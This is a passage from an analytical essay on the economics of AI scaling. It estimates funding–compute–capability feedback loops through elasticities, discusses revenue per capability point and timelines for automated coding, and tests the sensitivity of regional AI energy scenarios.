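### When capability pays for more capability

A longer-term forecast can't treat the capability score as fixed in advance, because investment helps determine it. Funding buys compute, compute raises capability, and capability attracts more funding. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of such a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps.

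Let B be a developer's annual budget, T its stock of compute and C its models' capability. Suppose the compute added each year is proportional to the budget, and call the elasticity of budget with respect to capability b and the elasticity of capability with respect to compute c. A one percent rise in compute then raises capability by c percent and the budget by b × c percent. The growth rate of compute is therefore

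ΔT/T ∝ B/T ∝ T^(bc − 1).

If bc is above 1, the percentage growth rate of compute rises as compute accumulates, without any outside cause. If bc is exactly 1, the rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. If bc is below 1, compute keeps growing, but the rate falls.

Cunningham and colleagues put c at about 6.5 when capability is measured as e raised to the ECI. The threshold for b is then 1/6.5 = 0.154, so the budget must rise by about 17 percent for each ECI point. The table shows a developer that doubles its compute in the first year.

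| Budget elasticity b | Loop strength bc | Compute after five years | Growth in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 13 times the start | 46% |
| 0.154 | 1.00 | 32 times | 100% |
| 0.20 | 1.30 | 138 times | 291% |

A range from 0.10 to 0.20 includes both a fading loop and an explosive one, even though it is not wide for this subject. No developer could sustain the growth in the last row for long, because it would run out of chips, power or investors' money. The elasticities would fall as the developer approached these limits. Cunningham and colleagues stress that an acceleration at one point need not last.

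The loop strength is closely related to Gui and Dai's comparison of exponents, and the capability scale cancels out of both. If budgets track willingness to pay and energy use tracks compute, the loop strength is λ/(1+α), and market-led scaling means a loop strength of at least 1. For the United States, λ/(1+α) is 3.46/2.47 = 1.40.

Plotting American investment against the ECI gives a very different result. Investment rose about 5 percent per point, so b is 0.05 and the loop strength is 0.33. The investment figures are the same, so most of the gap comes from the cost of capability. Gui and Dai infer that cost from the electricity use of three regions, while Cunningham and colleagues infer it from the training compute of individual models. I trust the second source more because it uses more data and measures something closer to what a developer buys. Using that source, the loop strength for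 American investment is below the threshold, so the loop fades.

Cunningham and colleagues leave calibrating this loop for future work, partly because economic loops are slower than the one inside the laboratories, where better AI speeds up AI research. For the research loop, they calculate that each ECI point would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. That estimate assumes that Anthropic's engineers became four times as productive over a 16-point gain in ECI, and they consider a fourfold increase very likely too high.

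In their model the loops' contributions add, so two loops that would each fade alone can together sustain an acceleration. Research contributes 0.56, so funding needs to contribute only 0.44 to bring the total to 1, and the threshold for b falls from 0.154 to 0.067. A larger budget also pays for more experiments, which would lower the threshold further.

Most of the data needed to settle this are missing. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much laboratories spend on running models for their own research, and little data on training compute since 2024. They found only occasional revenue figures and have no estimate of b.

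### Revenue per point of capability

The AI Futures Project uses revenue to estimate when its "Automated Coder" will arrive. In August 2026 it put the ECI at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Revenue has risen tenfold per 15 points, so simple extrapolation gives tenfold growth a year. The forecasters expect a slowdown and use five- to sevenfold growth as their median for the current rate. If the ECI grows 15 points a year, revenue then rises tenfold per 18 to 21 points. This adjustment lowers the strength of the funding loop from 1.0 to between 0.70 and 0.84, so which side of the threshold the loop is on depends on a judgment about the near future.

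The method also needs a guess at the leading company's annual revenue when the milestone arrives. If revenue is $65 billion a year now and grows sixfold annually, the milestone is about 1.5 years away for a guess of $1 trillion and about 2.8 years away for a guess of $10 trillion. If revenue only doubled each year, the same guesses would give 3.9 and 7.3 years, so the forecast is less sensitive to the guess when growth is fast.

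The AI Futures Project combines this method with one based on METR's time horizons and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It gives uplift the most weight because it is clearer what level of uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder. The three methods produce similar dates, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, takes this as some reason for more confidence. I think it is a fairly weak reason, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and each method relies on the same projection of AI progress. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but notes that it may still have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views.

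The ratio of revenue to capability also depends on whose revenue we use. The table covers a capability gain of about 18 points, from OpenAI's o1 at the end of 2024 to the AI Futures Project's 161. Friar published OpenAI's starting revenue figure, and the rest come from You and Bye. The last column multiplies growth in log revenue per point by 6.5.

| Revenue (billion dollars a year) | End of 2024 | Mid-2026 | ECI points per tenfold rise | Loop strength |
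|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 40 | 22 | 0.67 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 65 | 10 | 1.48 |
| Larger of the two | 6 | 65 | 18 | 0.84 |
| Both together | 6.5 | 105 | 15 | 0.99 |

Anthropic's growth came partly from overtaking OpenAI, and companies can't all gain market share at once, so its figure overstates how much the whole market responds to better models. OpenAI's figure understates the response because the company lost share. The combined figure avoids both problems and happens to match the AI Futures Project's tenfold rise per 15 points, though the group says it uses the leading developer's revenue.

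The companies also count sales differently. When customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic records the whole amount. Like an undercount of investment, this distorts measured growth only if the proportion changes, for example if Anthropic makes a growing share of its sales through cloud platforms.

None of these ratios isolates the effect of capability. If half of the growth in log revenue came from wider adoption of existing abilities, the combined loop strength would be about 0.5 instead of 0.99.

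### Whether revenue growth can continue

Forecasters disagree about how far to extrapolate revenue. One argument for caution is that every earlier technology company slowed down as it grew. Technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue almost never grow more than 100 percent a year, and the easiest customers and technical gains tend to come first. The surge of 2026 may also be a one-time event. You and Bye compare it with the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's annualized revenue rose more than tenfold to about $1 billion in 2023 and then only tripled in 2024. Coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold at the end of 2025.

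However, people who expected a slowdown have so far been wrong. The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and has grown even faster in 2026. If AI can eventually do most kinds of office work, its market is far larger than any earlier software's, and each new level of capability may start its own wave of adoption.

Growth may already be slowing. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and took around four months to double again. You and Bye caution that this is weak evidence because the dates and amounts are uncertain. They also calculate, though not as a forecast, that tripling every year would make AI revenue as large as today's world economy in about six years. This limits how long anyone can extrapolate the trend without expecting either a slowdown or a transformed economy.

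The two sides would learn most from a pause in AI progress. If revenue depended only on current capability, it would stop growing when models stopped improving. You and Bye expect it to keep growing for a while as more people adopt existing models. If they are right, a forecast based on elasticity alone would be too low during a pause. It would be too high if capability advanced quickly while adoption slowed, because the elasticity would attribute too much past growth to better models. A forecaster can reduce both errors by projecting adoption separately, for example from the number of paying customers and what each spends.

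### Scenarios that don't depend on the label

Gui and Dai use their estimates as anchors for scenarios, not to predict investment. They argue that none of their qualitative conclusions depends on how a single region is classified, because reclassifying a region into the other regime only moves it to a scenario they have already analyzed.

This claim is correct for their theoretical results, which cover both regimes. We can test it for the regional results by changing only λ in their calibrated model, again assuming strong climate pressure.

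| Region | Result with Gui and Dai's label | Result with the other label |
|---|---|---|
| United States | λ = 3.46: frontier, 0.6% renewable | λ = 1.98: the same |
| China | λ = 3.19: frontier, about 72% renewable | λ = 1.38: frontier, 100% renewable |
| European Union | λ = 1.98: capability 0.585, 100% renewable | λ of 2.47 or more: no model at all |

The American result doesn't need a label, because the market is so large relative to the energy bill that the developer goes to the frontier on fossil power for any λ above about 0.65. The policymaker then chooses renewable capacity by comparing its cost with that of the fossil power it replaces, which doesn't depend on λ.

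Whether fossil power remains depends on how China is labelled. If China is resource-led, its developer will go to the frontier only if renewables cover the whole load, and under strong climate pressure the policymaker builds enough of them. This case is plausible because the value of 1.38 is the estimate from the broader investment series that counts the same things in every year.

The European result changes most. A frontier model there would earn $19.42 billion, but its energy would cost $20.24 billion even if all of it were renewable. A resource-led developer therefore builds a smaller model, while a market-led developer builds nothing because the revenue from smaller models would cover even less of their energy bill. None of the four published scenarios has this outcome. It is fragile, since a frontier model would be profitable on renewable power if the market size were set to European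 investment in 2025, $20.92 billion.

Policy conclusions can depend on the label even when the label doesn't affect the outcome. Gui and Dai calculate that the price of fossil energy would have to rise by 283.6 percent before American capability depended on renewable capacity. With λ = 1.98, a rise of about 206 percent would be enough. Both are far larger than any likely carbon price would cause, so in this case a policymaker would probably draw the same conclusion from either.

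### What to report with an estimate

These examples suggest starting with the decision. For many decisions, there is a value of λ at which the best choice changes, and an analyst can often calculate it before fitting a model. If all plausible values fall on one side of it, as in Gui and Dai's American case, a rough estimate is good enough. If they fall on both sides, the analyst should report that the data don't determine the best choice and show what follows in each case.

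A reader also needs enough detail to recompute the estimate and see how it might fail. For the American fit, roughly the following would be enough.

| Item | What a report of the American estimate should state |
|---|---|
| Data | Private investment and the best MMMU score for 2023, 2024 and 2025, with the three pairs printed and the edition of each source named |
| Scale | Raw scores from 0 to 100; λ falls from 3.46 to 2.20 if chance performance counts as zero |
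| Form | A power law with constant market size, which caps investment at $371 billion |
| Interval | −19.3 to 26.2 for λ at 95 percent; for investment in one year at a score of 95, $151 billion to $638 billion at 50 percent |
| Alternatives | Results with capital expenditure, with other curves and with a market that grows by itself |
| Decision | The value of λ at which the recommendation changes, and what else it depends on |

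Anyone who uses the estimate to forecast should also decide in advance how to test the forecast. For 2026, this means naming the investment series and the benchmark, saying whether the forecast starts from the fitted line or from the 2025 figure, and publishing the interval before the new data arrive. The 2026 observation would add a second residual degree of freedom, and it would be the first observation the analyst hadn't seen when choosing the model.
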